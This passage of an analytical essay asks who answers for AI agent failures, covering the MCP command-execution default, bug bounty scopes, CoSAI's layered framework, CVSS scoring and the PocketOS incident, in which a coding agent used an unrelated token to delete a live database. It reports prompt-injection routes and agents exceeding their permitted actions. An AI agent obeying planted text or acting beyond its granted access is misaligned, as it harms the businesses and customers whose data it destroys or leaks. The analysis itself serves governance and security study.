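A more useful test is whether the maker could have chosen a safer default without spoiling the feature, and whether it had reason to expect misuse of the existing one. OX suggested that developers either declare the permitted commands in advance or set a flag clearly named as allowing unsafe commands. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who led the research, told TechTalks that this would preserve MCP's usefulness. The SDK receives only a string of text, with no indication of whether the developer or a visitor wrote it, so the flag would have to cover every command not declared beforehand. A developer could still set the flag carelessly, but a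 colleague or an automated scanner could then find the danger in the code. OX's proposal is very close to CISA's loosening guide.

The change would have forced many developers to edit working applications, but MCP's maintainers have been willing to ask that of them for other reasons. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists, among the revisions in the July 2026 specification, the removal of sessions and of the opening handshake between client and server. It lists no change to how stdio starts programs. The maintainers also adopted a policy of giving at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature, which could have allowed developers time to prepare for a stricter default.

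As for whether misuse was expected, Delimarsky (2025) warned in July 2025, in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, that attackers could distribute harmful commands inside MCP configurations. The warning concerned one-click installation and led to the rule about showing users the full command. OX's report in January covered web applications that accept commands from visitors, which Delimarsky's warning did not.

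On the narrow question, OX has the better argument. A dangerous default with no warning in the code is a flaw when a warning would be so easy to add. It is less serious than "critical, systemic vulnerability" suggests, because an attacker still needs a separate way to supply a command. Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, told Muncaster that the problem looks more like a failure by applications to check their input. But he also worried that if MCP stays as it is, the repair has to happen "at thousands of integration points".

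### How far one repair would reach

OX claims that a patch at the root would have protected millions of users "instantly", but its own attacks suggest more limited protection. The table compares each attack route with the main proposal, which would let the SDK start only commands declared in advance.

| Route of attack | How the command gets in | Would the restriction stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Open web interface | A visitor supplies it | Yes, if visitors can't alter the list |
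| Bypassed filter | A visitor misuses the options of a permitted command | Yes, if the list fixes the options too |
| Coding tool | The agent edits the configuration file | Only if the agent can't edit the list |
| Marketplace | A user installs a malicious server | No, because the user means to run it |

The second row comes from Flowise, a tool for building agents. Its developers knew about the risk and had followed the maintainers' recommendations, permitting only certain commands and stripping out special characters. OX got past these restrictions in a single step because one of the permitted programs could launch others.

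OX presents the case as proof that application developers can't carry this burden, and it is good evidence for that. It also counts against another of OX's proposals, building a list of permitted commands into the SDK. If that list allowed the same launcher without restricting its options, the same trick would work, and every copy of the SDK would contain the error.

The protection would arrive only as each project updated its SDK, and the 18.9% of applications with their own client layer would get none. Still, one change would reach about four in five applications. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts SDK downloads at over 400 million a month, four times as many as at the start of the year. The alternative is to patch each product separately. LiteLLM, which gives developers one interface to many models, fixed its own weakness, but VentureBeat notes that a company that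 installs that patch today and sets up a different MCP server tomorrow gets the old default again.

The July specification moved more of the security work to developers. It removes several weaknesses in the protocol and requires stronger authorization, according to SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026), which summarises a report by the internet company Akamai. But the protocol no longer tracks sessions, so developers must now stop attackers from tampering with the information that applications carry between requests. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, likewise sees enforcement moving from the protocol to "your endpoints and developers".

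### What bug-report programmes leave out

AI vendors draw a similar line when they decide which reports from outside researchers to accept. Many run a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for finding flaws. The programme's scope shows what the vendor will treat as a defect in its own product.

Google (2023) accepted reports of prompt injections that a victim couldn't see and that changed the victim's account or assets. It excluded jailbreaks, in which users persuade a model to produce forbidden content in their own sessions, and sent those reports to a separate channel. When Google started a dedicated AI programme in October 2025, it left out prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google wants to hear about content problems but considers a bounty the wrong way to deal with them. The programme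 does pay for attacks that make Google's AI act on a victim's account without permission, but not for injections that only make the model produce odd text.

OpenAI runs separate bug bounty programmes for safety and security. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* invites reports of problems that pose real risks "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". These include text from an outsider that reliably hijacks someone else's agent. Jailbreaks are out of scope, according to awesome-ai-radar's *OpenAI Launches Safety Bug Bounty for AI Agent Vulnerabilities*. OpenAI therefore pays for reports of what happened to the shop's agent, but may treat it as a safety problem rather than a security one.

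The attack must also work at least half the time, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*. This threshold makes sense for staff who must reproduce each report, since a model can respond differently to the same text. But it is a poor measure of danger, because attackers can try repeatedly. An injection that works one time in five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

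MCP's maintainers exclude some reports because of who could carry out the attack. If a local server can only crash the application that started it, they treat the fault as an ordinary bug, but they count it as a vulnerability if someone can trigger it over a network. They accept no vulnerability reports for their sample servers, which a separate Model Context Protocol *Security Policy* describes as educational examples. That description is fair, but it won't stop people from deploying the servers.

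Researchers complain that vendors use such rules to avoid work. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* says that its writer's colleagues reported flaws in several AI tools over six to eight months, and that vendors "almost universally" replied that these weren't their problem. PointGuard AI's *Debating AI Security Shared Responsibility While the House is On Fire* accuses vendors of "responsibility deflection" and gives the example of Salesforce, which answered one set of findings by calling them specific to a configuration and pointing to human oversight. Both complaints come from security companies, and neither includes a count of rejected reports, so it is hard to know how common the practice is.

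Vendors have a reasonable case for not paying for jailbreaks. People who jailbreak a model are usually attacking their own session, and new wordings appear faster than anyone could pay for them. The case is much weaker for prompt injection, where the victim did nothing wrong and may never see the injected text. A vendor can still fix a problem it doesn't pay for, but a deployer would be wise to read the exclusions as a list of failures it may have to contain by itself.

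### Criminals, volunteers and unexpected uses

When a criminal exploits a flawed security control, both the criminal and the control's maker should answer for the harm. Security controls are meant to resist criminals, so their makers should expect attacks. Makers sometimes object that the criminal caused the harm, but that argument would also excuse everyone else, including deployers, and regulators haven't accepted it from them. Capital One, for example, had already paid its fine over the intrusion into its systems when a jury convicted Paige Thompson of it in 2022.

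Open-source software raises a more serious difficulty. Volunteers write much of the code inside commercial products and give it away, and many would stop if a stranger's data breach could bankrupt them. The 2023 strategy therefore placed responsibility on the company that builds a free component into a commercial product, and explicitly not on the component's developer. That works well where such a company exists. But if the shop installs a volunteer's mail connector directly, there is no vendor in between, and the shop answers for the damage, as it would under the access argument.

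MCP is hard to place on either side of that line. The code is free, and Anthropic gave the protocol to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in December 2025, a month before OX's report. But according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed*, Anthropic still maintains the SDKs that contain the disputed default. It also sells products that use MCP. The reasons for sparing an unpaid maintainer hardly apply to Anthropic, but they do apply to some of the small projects on OX's list, which inherited the default and then had to write the patches.

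Makers also can't foresee every use. LangFlow's developers intended it for local machines, but other people chose to put 915 copies on the public internet. It would be unfair to hold a maker responsible for uses it neither encouraged nor knew about. However, what makers can foresee changes over time. Hirschberg observes that developer tools run commands from files on the assumption that a person has looked at the file first, and that coding agents break this assumption because they can write the files themselves. A designer could perhaps have missed that in 2024, but a maker who leaves the default unchanged after the attack on Windsurf does so knowing about this use.

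The case for holding the maker responsible is weaker for the model than for MCP. Dempsey's minimum standard relies on weaknesses that a maker can easily avoid, and for MCP, OX could point to a flag that takes one line of code. Prompt injection has no comparable fix. A rule against shipping models open to injection would forbid every model now on sale, and a rule that made the provider pay for each successful attack would make it insure databases it has never seen. A standard could reasonably require care in the provider's work, such as testing against current attacks, publishing how often they succeed and repairing what it can. Even if a provider did all of that, the shop's agent might still obey the white text, and there would be no careless maker to answer for the 49,999 records.

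## The case for giving each layer its own owner

The problem with both the access argument and the maker argument is that the party held responsible doesn't control the whole agent. The shop can't retrain the model, and the model provider can't see the shop's database. A third view is that whoever controls a layer of the agent should answer for what goes wrong in that layer.

### CoSAI's five layers

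The fullest version of this approach is the framework that CoSAI's governing board approved on 26 May 2026. Cisco, Intel, Meta, IBM and Anthropic contributed to it, according to CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?* (2026), so some of the companies that would be responsible under the framework helped write it.

CoSAI's basic rule is that each component should have "exactly one accountable party". It wants the rule because a company may buy its model, cloud and agent framework under separate contracts, with nobody watching the points where they meet. After an incident, the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its customer, and the application team blames the model.

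The accountable party does not have to do the work itself. CoSAI makes the organisation using the agent accountable for identity and access management, while the cloud or platform provider is responsible for carrying it out.

Five of CoSAI's eight roles are suppliers of models, data, the service that runs a model, the platform underneath it, and the framework for building agents. The other three are the application developer, the system's users, and those who govern it, such as risk officers.

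CoSAI applies the layers to a customer-facing chatbot connected to a database. An attacker uses prompt injection to get past the chatbot's guardrails, and the chatbot exposes personal information.

| Layer | What it covers | Who answers in the chatbot case |
|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Policy, regulation, staff training | The deployer, for having a plan to respond to incidents |
| Information | Which data exists and who may use it | The deployer, for classifying the data and deciding what the chatbot may access |
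| Application | The software around the model, including its tools | The developer, for guardrails, input checks and limits on data access |
| Platform | The services that host and run the model | The platform provider, for isolating customers from one another |
| Model provider | Training and known weaknesses | The model provider, for susceptibility to injection and for documenting it |

In the case of the shop's white-text email, the model provider would have more responsibility under this approach than under the access argument, because it would have to answer for how readily the model obeyed the email. The framework's maker would have the main responsibility for safety controls on tools such as the mail sender.

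CoSAI's answer for the 49,999 extra records is close to the access argument. The developer should have limited what the agent could read, and the deployer should have decided what it needed to read. If the shop built the agent itself, it is both developer and deployer. If an outside developer built it, the two can still argue over who is responsible, because the developer can say that nobody told it which records to exclude.

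### Who answers for a prompt

An agent combines text from several sources into each prompt, so CoSAI assigns responsibility for each kind of text separately. As in the cloud model, who is responsible depends on how much the customer rents.

| Text that reaches the model | Rented infrastructure | Rented platform | Finished software |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's question or data | Customer | Customer | Customer |
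| Standing instructions | Customer | Customer | Application developer |
| Documents the system retrieves | Customer | Shared | Application developer |
| Prompts for planning, calling tools and linking steps | Customer | Agent platform provider | Application developer |
| Built-in safety instructions | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider |

A customer who rents only infrastructure answers for everything except the model's built-in safety instructions, while one who buys finished software answers only for the questions and data that go into it.

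Responsibility is harder to assign for text from outsiders. When the shop's agent reads a stranger's email, the email could count as user input or as a retrieved document. The shop answers for user input under every arrangement, but if it bought finished software, the application developer answers for retrieved documents. CoSAI says its chatbot case has two points of responsibility for prompt injection, which include data sources upstream and downstream, but the table doesn't show which row covers such an email.

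One cell in the table also reads "shared", which is hard to reconcile with a rule of exactly one accountable party. CoSAI's list of the evidence each layer should produce similarly names two accountable parties for the information, application and platform layers. And when an agent works with little supervision, the agent platform provider takes on "shared accountability" with the application developer.

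CoSAI could reply that a layer is not a component, and that people should keep dividing the layers until each piece has one owner. That works for a filter or a server, but it is much harder for an agent's behaviour, which depends on the model, its instructions and its tools together.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how a coding agent deleted the company's live database. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

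The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, it found that some credentials didn't match. It tried to solve this by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. The deletion required an access token, which the agent found in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.

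The agent sent Railway one request with that token. The volume named in the request held the production database, and within nine seconds the database and the backups attached to the volume were gone. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

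When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. This explanation, which Crane presents as a confession, is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can plausibly explain an action without an accurate record of why it took it. The request and the token's permissions are better evidence, and Crane and Railway agree on both.

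The PocketOS case complements CoSAI's chatbot example because nobody attacked PocketOS. It may also be more typical of reported harm. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam et al., 2026) collected reports of agent incidents from January 2025 to October 2026. Of the 72 incidents that caused harm outside a test or demonstration, 62 had no attacker and only two were prompt injection. The reports probably understate attacks, though, because deletions are hard to miss, while a company may never notice that an agent has leaked its customer list.

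### Crane's account and Railway's

Railway replied in a blog post by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree about the request but differ on much of its context.

| Issue | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Token scope | Every token had full power, although customers had asked for limits for years | Narrower tokens existed, but this one covered the whole account |
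| Warnings | None when PocketOS created the token, and no confirmation before the deletion | The token page didn't make the right choice obvious, and the API ran any authenticated request |
| Backups | Railway kept them on the volume they were supposed to protect | Off-site disaster backups also existed, and the customer's backups only looked unavailable |
| Recovery | No firm answer after more than 30 hours | Railway recovered the database |

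Each side is partly right about token scope. Railway offered tokens for a single workspace or project, and a project token could be limited to one environment, such as staging. So Crane overstates in calling every token "effectively root", meaning all-powerful. But Abdelwahab doesn't describe an ordinary token that can only change domains. Railway offered fine-grained permissions only through a sign-in method for outside apps. If PocketOS needed to manage the domains of its live services, a token limited to production might still have been able to delete the production volume. The narrower tokens would have protected PocketOS's other projects, but perhaps not this database.

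Railway mostly concedes the point about warnings. Abdelwahab writes that "the path of least resistance" gave the token more access than the work required. Railway's documentation did warn that wiping a volume deletes its backups, so PocketOS could have known about that danger, though Crane says the warning was buried.

The accounts of the backups differ mostly because they were written at different times. When Crane posted, Railway still couldn't say whether recovery was possible, and PocketOS had already restored a three-month-old copy. By 27 April, Crane had reported that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). The outlet had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion.

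Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had long had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API took effect at once. Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to the API and delayed the deletion of backups too. It also promised to make the scope of each token clearer.

### What each party could have changed

Four parties had some control over the outcome.

- **Anthropic** could have trained the model to stop and ask when it met a credential problem, and not to use a credential it had found outside the task.
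- **Cursor** could have kept the agent away from unrelated files, or required a person to approve any request that deletes something on an outside service. Crane says Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive actions.
- **PocketOS** could have kept the token somewhere the agent couldn't read, and kept a recent backup with another company.
- **Railway** could have offered a token for domain work alone and applied its existing delay to the API.

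Crane blames the incident on Cursor, Railway and the backup design. Crane doesn't list PocketOS, though it chose to keep only a three-month-old copy outside Railway. Crane had also contacted lawyers by then, which is a reason to read this allocation of blame with some care.

PocketOS and Cursor had both given the agent written rules. The rule the agent quoted afterwards forbids destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses PocketOS as an example of a boundary that existed only in words. The paper's method for assessing losses caused by AI gives such rules a low score unless something outside the model enforces them.

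Railway's delay was probably the easiest of these changes to justify. Railway had already built it for people using the website, and it didn't require anyone to predict why an agent might delete a volume. It would also have worked against a thief with a stolen token, as long as someone noticed within two days. Railway must store the data for longer, and some customers need deleted data to be gone, but deletions through the website already had both drawbacks.

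### The missing role

None of CoSAI's roles fits Railway well. CoSAI defines an AI platform provider as a supplier of infrastructure for hosting, training or running models. One of that role's duties, giving customers good tools for controlling access, fits Railway well, but Railway doesn't meet the definition because it hosted PocketOS's database and not the model. The data provider role fits no better, since its duties concern the quality, origin, privacy and classification of data.

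Read literally, CoSAI would make PocketOS accountable for access management and give Cursor the main duty for controlling how the agent used tools, but it would make nobody accountable for the missing 48-hour delay. This gap is serious because Railway, like AWS and Snowflake before it, could have made its customers safer without knowing their business.

Other deletions show how much can depend on this role. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) compares PocketOS with two earlier cases. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit, a company that hosts and builds software, deleted a customer's production database during a freeze on changes. The agent said a rollback was impossible, but Replit's platform restored the data. In February 2026 another agent deleted the database of DataTalks.Club on AWS, together with its automatic snapshots. The data was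 restored a day later from a snapshot that AWS support had kept internally. In all three cases the surviving copy was somewhere the agent couldn't reach.

Kaya and colleagues also tested how database software handles an agent's mistakes. They gave six small language models ordinary tasks that contained hazards, such as freeing disk space, across nine database systems with their standard settings. Apache Cassandra takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table, and none of its 432 trials ended in permanent loss of protected data, compared with 15% of trials on MySQL and SQLite.

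The difference looks smaller when only original records are counted, because in more than half of the trials with losses, the agent had destroyed only a backup copy of one table. By that count, permanent loss ranged from zero on Cassandra to 11% on Valkey, another database system, and some of Valkey's losses resulted from where the researchers had put the data. The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of database, with losses ranging from 3.0% to 16.8% across models. So the model still matters when a database has a good undo function, but only the database's maker or host can make that function standard for everyone.

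The simple remedy for CoSAI's gap is to add a role for the resource owner. That owner would be accountable for the permissions it offers, for what happens when somebody uses them, and for whether customers can undo the result. It can't be accountable for knowing what each customer intended, because a deletion request from an agent can look exactly like one from a script the customer wrote on purpose.

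### Harm when every layer works

A deeper objection is that an agent can cause harm even when every part works as its owner promised. Vellante and Case's analysis for SiliconANGLE describes an agent with a valid identity, approved access to customer records in Salesforce and permission to send email. It sends sensitive records to the wrong person, even though the identity system, the database and the mail service all work correctly.

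*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about skills, which are add-ons that give an agent new abilities. Each skill may pass a safety review, yet an agent that combines them may break a regulation. A reviewer who looks at one skill at a time can't see this, and each skill's author can show that their skill passed.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make AI agents fail. The agents had email accounts, permanent storage and the ability to run commands. One agent faced a conflict over keeping an email confidential. It had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email program without properly checking that the sensitive information was gone. The missing tool was harmless alone and the ability to run commands was useful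 for other work, but together they led the agent to attempt a small task in a drastic way.

A defender of separate owners for each layer can answer that somebody chose to combine those parts and should own the combination. CoSAI already makes the application developer accountable for the security of integrations. In the Salesforce case, the developer or deployer could have limited which addresses the agent could write to. In the laboratory, the researchers had placed no restrictions on the agents' use of tools. So when people claim that no layer failed, often no one had been assigned responsibility for the combination.

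This answer returns responsibility for the hardest failures to the developer and deployer, who may not be able to foresee them. A deployer with twenty tools has 190 pairs of tools to consider, and longer sequences add more combinations.

The PocketOS case shows the difficulty in a different form, because whether Railway's layer failed depends on the standard applied. Railway's API accepted a valid token, as it always had for automated scripts, and its documentation described what would happen to the backups, so the layer worked on Railway's own terms. It failed only by a higher standard, under which a host should make it hard to delete data irreversibly by accident. Naming an owner for each layer doesn't set that standard. Someone must decide what each layer's controls have to do before anyone can answer CoSAI's question about which layer's controls failed.

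CoSAI's framework also "does not define consequences for accountability failures", and leaves enforcement, liability and repair to regulation, contracts and company policy. That is reasonable for an industry body with no power to fine anyone, but it means an owner can accept accountability on paper and lose nothing by neglecting it. Contracts can fill this gap if the parties negotiate them, and CoSAI tells companies to check that their contracts do.

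### Following the decision instead

Vellante and Case would assign ownership along the path of a decision, because a single request can pass through several agents, models and companies before anything happens. Their chain has five steps, and each one, along with each handover between them, should have a named owner before the agent starts work. Applied to PocketOS, it looks like this:

- **Intent:** what result did the business want? PocketOS wanted a routine task finished in staging, and nobody asked for a deletion.
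- **Authority:** who allowed the agent to act? PocketOS stored the token and Railway had given it its powers, but nobody had granted it to the agent for this task.
- **Action:** what ran, and which controls applied at that moment? Cursor's agent sent the request and Railway carried it out, with no approval or delay.
- **Consequence:** what changed for the business and for others? Rental companies lost access to three months of bookings.
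- **Recovery:** who restores the system and decides that it is safe to continue? Railway held the surviving copy, and only PocketOS and its customers could tell which bookings were right.

This brings out two things that layers tend to hide. At the authority step, the agent used a valid token but acted with a permission that nobody had chosen to give it. Recovery also becomes a job with its own owner. PocketOS had restarted from an old backup and rebuilt some bookings by hand before Railway recovered the original database. Someone would then have had to reconcile the recovered records with anything customers had entered in the meantime. Vellante and Case give this kind of problem a good deal of attention, because restoring a database doesn't show which payments, messages or permissions are still valid.

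They also want companies to settle who can stop an agent. Stopping one in time can be hard. CoSAI's scale of human intervention includes an immediate halt within ten seconds, but the PocketOS deletion took nine. When Vellante and Case asked AJ Shipley of the security company CrowdStrike about a kill switch, Shipley said the company had no general one in the sense they meant. It preferred to give agents no standing privileges, granting access only when a task needs it.

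The decision chain doesn't remove the need for layers. Four companies' products were involved at the action step, and someone has to ask what each company should have done. The chain works better as a list of questions for one deployment than as a general division of duties between industries. Vellante and Case describe it as an operating model and leave it to contracts and the law to decide who pays.

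### Tracing each party's contribution

Some researchers would rather measure what each party contributed than agree on owners in advance. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) illustrates the difficulty. One company supplies training data, another trains a model, a third adapts it, a fourth deploys it, and then a user causes harm with it. Proving that one design choice in a model with billions of parameters caused one harmful output takes expertise, money and perhaps access to private systems.

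Hu and colleagues propose a formula. A party's causal contribution is

*contribution = P(harm, given what happened) − P(harm, had that party's decisions been removed or neutralised)*

Under this approach, a party's contribution counts only if the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm, judged by what a well-informed company in its position should have known. Each party's share of responsibility is proportional to its counted contribution. Any remaining responsibility falls to institutions, such as regulators or certification bodies, that could have closed the gap and didn't. All the shares, including those of the institutions, add up to one.

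The formula rewards foresight and stops a company from avoiding responsibility just because many others were involved. But it can ignore how careless each party was. Suppose the PocketOS loss required the model's choice to delete, Cursor's lack of an approval step, PocketOS's stored token and Railway's immediate deletion. Removing any one of the four would have prevented the loss, so each party's contribution is one. If each could have foreseen the harm, all four get equal shares, even if one made a small slip and another had ignored the danger for years.

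Redundant causes create the opposite problem. If two contractors had each left a copy of the token in a different file, removing either copy would have changed nothing, because the agent could have used the other. Each contractor's contribution would then be zero, and neither would be held responsible. The formula also fixes only the ratios between the parties. It doesn't determine how much of the total should go to institutions, because it defines their share as whatever remains.

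Hu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe these contributions directly, and suggest estimating them from detailed records and from reruns with parts removed. In their preliminary experiments, programs that monitored agents on four benchmarks could predict, better than chance, which attempts were heading for failure. On web tasks, an agent that kept clicking without typing anything had about a 52% risk of failure. These predictions could help someone stop an agent early, but they don't show whose decision caused the failure. The researchers rely on their own judgment when they attribute a badly chosen search to the developer of a skill.

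Wang and colleagues come closer to measuring causes. They rebuild a reported incident offline, along with a matching version that lacks only the hazard blamed in the report, and run current models several times in each. For the Replit case, they gave an agent a software bug to fix in a project whose tests shared the production database, so running the tests wiped the production records. The models wiped the records in about half of these sessions, but in none of 15 sessions where the tests used a temporary database.

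Across 108 rebuilt cases, five models repeated the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, depending on the model, and in at most 1% of sessions without the hazard. In these main runs, the five models did not reproduce the harm in 51 of the cases. The reported reproduction rate of 89% of cases includes later attempts with older or weaker models and with revised versions of the tests.

This is good evidence that the shared database mattered, though it doesn't settle who should answer for it. The database made the loss possible, but a more careful model would also have helped, since the models avoided wiping it in about half of the sessions. A court or an insurer would still have to decide how much to expect of each company.

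Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, assigns responsibility according to what each party accepted, which avoids measurement. Under the "Downstream Principle", a party that receives a request or an offer is responsible for choosing to accept it. The model's provider answers for responding to a prompt, the agent's operator for acting on the response, and the tool's side for allowing access. Unlike CoSAI, Burgess includes the resource owner among the responsible parties, so Railway would have to answer for accepting the deletion request.

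Burgess then weakens that result by pointing out that users usually agree to use a tool at their own risk. That leaves the provider responsible only for serious bugs, and the agent's owner has "the ultimate responsibility". For PocketOS, this largely restores the access argument, unless deleting a business's data without delay counts as a serious bug in the API. Accepting a request also means less when the receiver can't tell whether the request was deliberate or a mistake.

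All of these methods need records, and one company rarely holds them all. Leung and colleagues list what an investigator would want: the prompts, the retrieved material, the model version, its memory, the tool calls, credentials and approvals, and the actions that followed. In a case like PocketOS, a log of the deletion alone would show a valid request from an authorised customer, because nobody broke in. The host can show which token arrived, the customer can show why the token existed, and the companies behind the agent are best placed to show what the model had read before using the token.

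## Whether a flaw can be rated apart from its consequences

All the positions so far assume that a flaw is separate from the damage it leads to, so that different parties could answer for each. Security teams assume the same when they rate vulnerabilities, and their rules show how far the assumption holds.

Many of them use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10. The current edition is version 4.0 (2023), from FIRST, a US non-profit that supports security response teams.

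### Two kinds of harm, two raters

A CVSS base score combines exploitability with impact. Exploitability covers how easy the attack is, including whether it works over the internet and whether the attacker needs an account. Impact covers harm to confidentiality (whether data leaks), integrity (whether someone can alter the data) and availability (whether the system keeps running).

In version 4.0, the rater gives two sets of impact ratings, one for the vulnerable system, which contains the flaw, and one for any subsequent systems, meaning other systems that the attack harms. Version 3.1 had only one set, plus a metric called Scope that recorded whether the harm crossed a security boundary. Having two sets looks well suited to agents, since a rater could assess the misled agent in one and the leaked database in the other.

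The supplier usually publishes the CVSS base score, which assumes a reasonable worst case, and the customer can then adjust it with environmental metrics. In one of FIRST's examples, a service runs with administrator privileges by default, so a takeover would have a high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. A customer that runs the service with reduced privileges can lower each rating to "low". A shop that replaces a key to every record with a key to one case could make the same kind of adjustment, so CVSS can account for limits on access.

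Product maintainers and the US government's National Vulnerability Database typically publish only base scores, without the customer's environmental metrics. If a customer leaves those metrics blank, the score keeps the supplier's ratings and treats the affected system as highly important to the customer. When setting the base score, the rater assumes that the system has any particular configuration the attack needs. The rater would therefore score a flaw that matters only when an agent holds a broad key as though every customer had granted one. FIRST warns that base scores measure severity and should not be used alone to judge risk.

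### One library, scored at its worst and at zero

Software libraries make it harder to say what a base score describes, because a library does nothing until someone builds it into a product. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* tells raters to assume the reasonable worst case and, where possible, to state their assumptions.

The example is a library that converts images. Programs that use it could well accept images from strangers over a network and pass them to the library unchecked, so the rater assumes that an attacker can reach the flaw remotely. If the library might run with normal or high privileges, the rater assumes high privileges.

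Each product that contains a faulty library needs its own score. A product that opens only local files gets a lower rating for how remotely someone can attack it. A product that never calls the faulty function scores 0, even though it contains the same code.

So the library's published score reflects both the code and a guess about what customers will do. The maker of an agent framework would likewise have to rate a flaw as though some customer had given the agent high privileges, which fits the argument that makers should expect ordinary use to include wide access.

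The score of 0 is more useful for frameworks than for models. A shop can disregard a flaw in a framework's calendar connector if it never switches the connector on, but it has to account for the model's vulnerability to planted text because every email goes through the model.

### VEX statements

A supplier can announce such a result in a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, a machine-readable notice of whether a named vulnerability affects a named product. The vulnerability is often in a component that somebody else wrote. A supplier that declares its product unaffected can give a reason, for example that the product never runs the faulty code. Customers then know they needn't rush to patch the product.

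The CVE Program's *CVE Technical Workshop Meeting Notes 2025* (2025) describe a workshop of about 250 people whose topics included VEX adoption. The programme, which runs the CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities, has planned a feature similar to VEX for its own records. Its *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* describe a pilot in which a supplier such as Microsoft could add its own status to the entry for an upstream component such as curl, a common data-transfer tool.

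These statements suit a library function that a product either calls or doesn't. They suit agents less well, because limiting an agent's access usually reduces the harm without removing it. The shop's agent can be misled in both the wide and the narrow set-up, so "affected" is accurate for both, even though the wide one puts 50,000 records at risk and the narrow one puts only one at risk. The customer also has to trust the supplier, which has an interest in declaring its product unaffected.

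### Which system the database belongs to

Splitting the impact ratings works only if raters know where the vulnerable system ends. FIRST says that when a web application is open to SQL injection, its database usually does not count as a subsequent system if the two share credentials, because they are then "part of the same security scope". Someone who controls the application already has whatever trust the database gives it.

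FIRST wrote that rule for web applications, so applying it to the support agent is an extrapolation. In the wide set-up, the agent holds a credential that the database accepts for every record. Under the rule, that credential makes the database part of the vulnerable system, so the loss of 50,000 records counts as direct harm to that system. The rater would mark the vulnerable system's confidentiality impact as "high" and might enter nothing under subsequent systems.

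In the narrow set-up, the database host checks each request against the case the agent is working on. Because the database applies its own policy, and controlling the agent isn't enough to satisfy that policy, the database stays outside the vulnerable system. The agent can still disclose the one record it has open, which would be rated "low", or perhaps none if the record only reaches the customer it concerns.

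The model, the framework and the attacker's email are the same in both cases. The key determines how large the flawed system is, much as correct code in Hardy's compiler became a flaw once the compiler had an extra licence. People can rate the agent and the database separately only if something enforces a boundary between them, and whether anything does depends on the database host as well as the shop.

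Another of FIRST's tests could give a different answer. If a system serves only one other system, the two count as one, as with a database that exists solely for a smart speaker. The shop's customer database probably also serves its website and its accounts staff, so it looks like a separate system, even when the agent has a key to all of it. A rater could defend either choice, and practitioners do struggle with this. In *Subsequent system impact/changed scope in CVSS calculation for security advisories*, someone who scores flaws for the XWiki project reports having "a hard time understanding how to fill this part".

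Raters must also decide how far to follow a flaw's consequences. Suppose a flaw reveals an administrator's password to a stranger on the internet. FIRST would count only the leak, because the stranger may have nowhere to use the password. If the attacker already has an ordinary account on the same machine, FIRST would count full control of that machine. To rate a leaked agent token, the rater would need to know what the token opens and who can use it, and the maker of the leaking component usually knows neither.

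### What counts as a vulnerability

Before anyone scores a flaw, someone has to decide whether it counts as a vulnerability. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose latest version took effect in August, define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm a product's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A coding error that an attacker can't use in this way shouldn't get a CVE entry. The definition therefore requires some consequence, but not one of any particular size.

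CVE Numbering Authorities assign entries, and many are suppliers that cover their own products. The authority with the most appropriate scope, often the supplier, gets the first chance to assign an entry. If a flaw is already public and that authority refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation decides whether a vulnerability exists and can direct someone else to assign the entry. A supplier that finds a flaw in a component it uses must first defer to the component's maker, if that maker is also a numbering authority.

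These rules give makers a lot of influence, but not complete control, over whether a flaw officially belongs to them. Others can dispute a decision. An authority that can't reach a clear decision should assign an entry, and it can't refuse solely because the product uses AI.

When a product is vulnerable because of how it uses another product's function or specification, the number of CVE entries depends on whether that function or specification can be used securely. If it can, the CVE Program gives each vulnerable implementation its own entry; otherwise, they all share one. The separate entries for products in the Model Context Protocol dispute fit the maintainers' view that careful developers can use the local transport safely.

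The rules could leave the shop's 50,000-record leak with no entry at all. The table applies them to each part of the wide set-up.

| What went wrong | The most relevant rule | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
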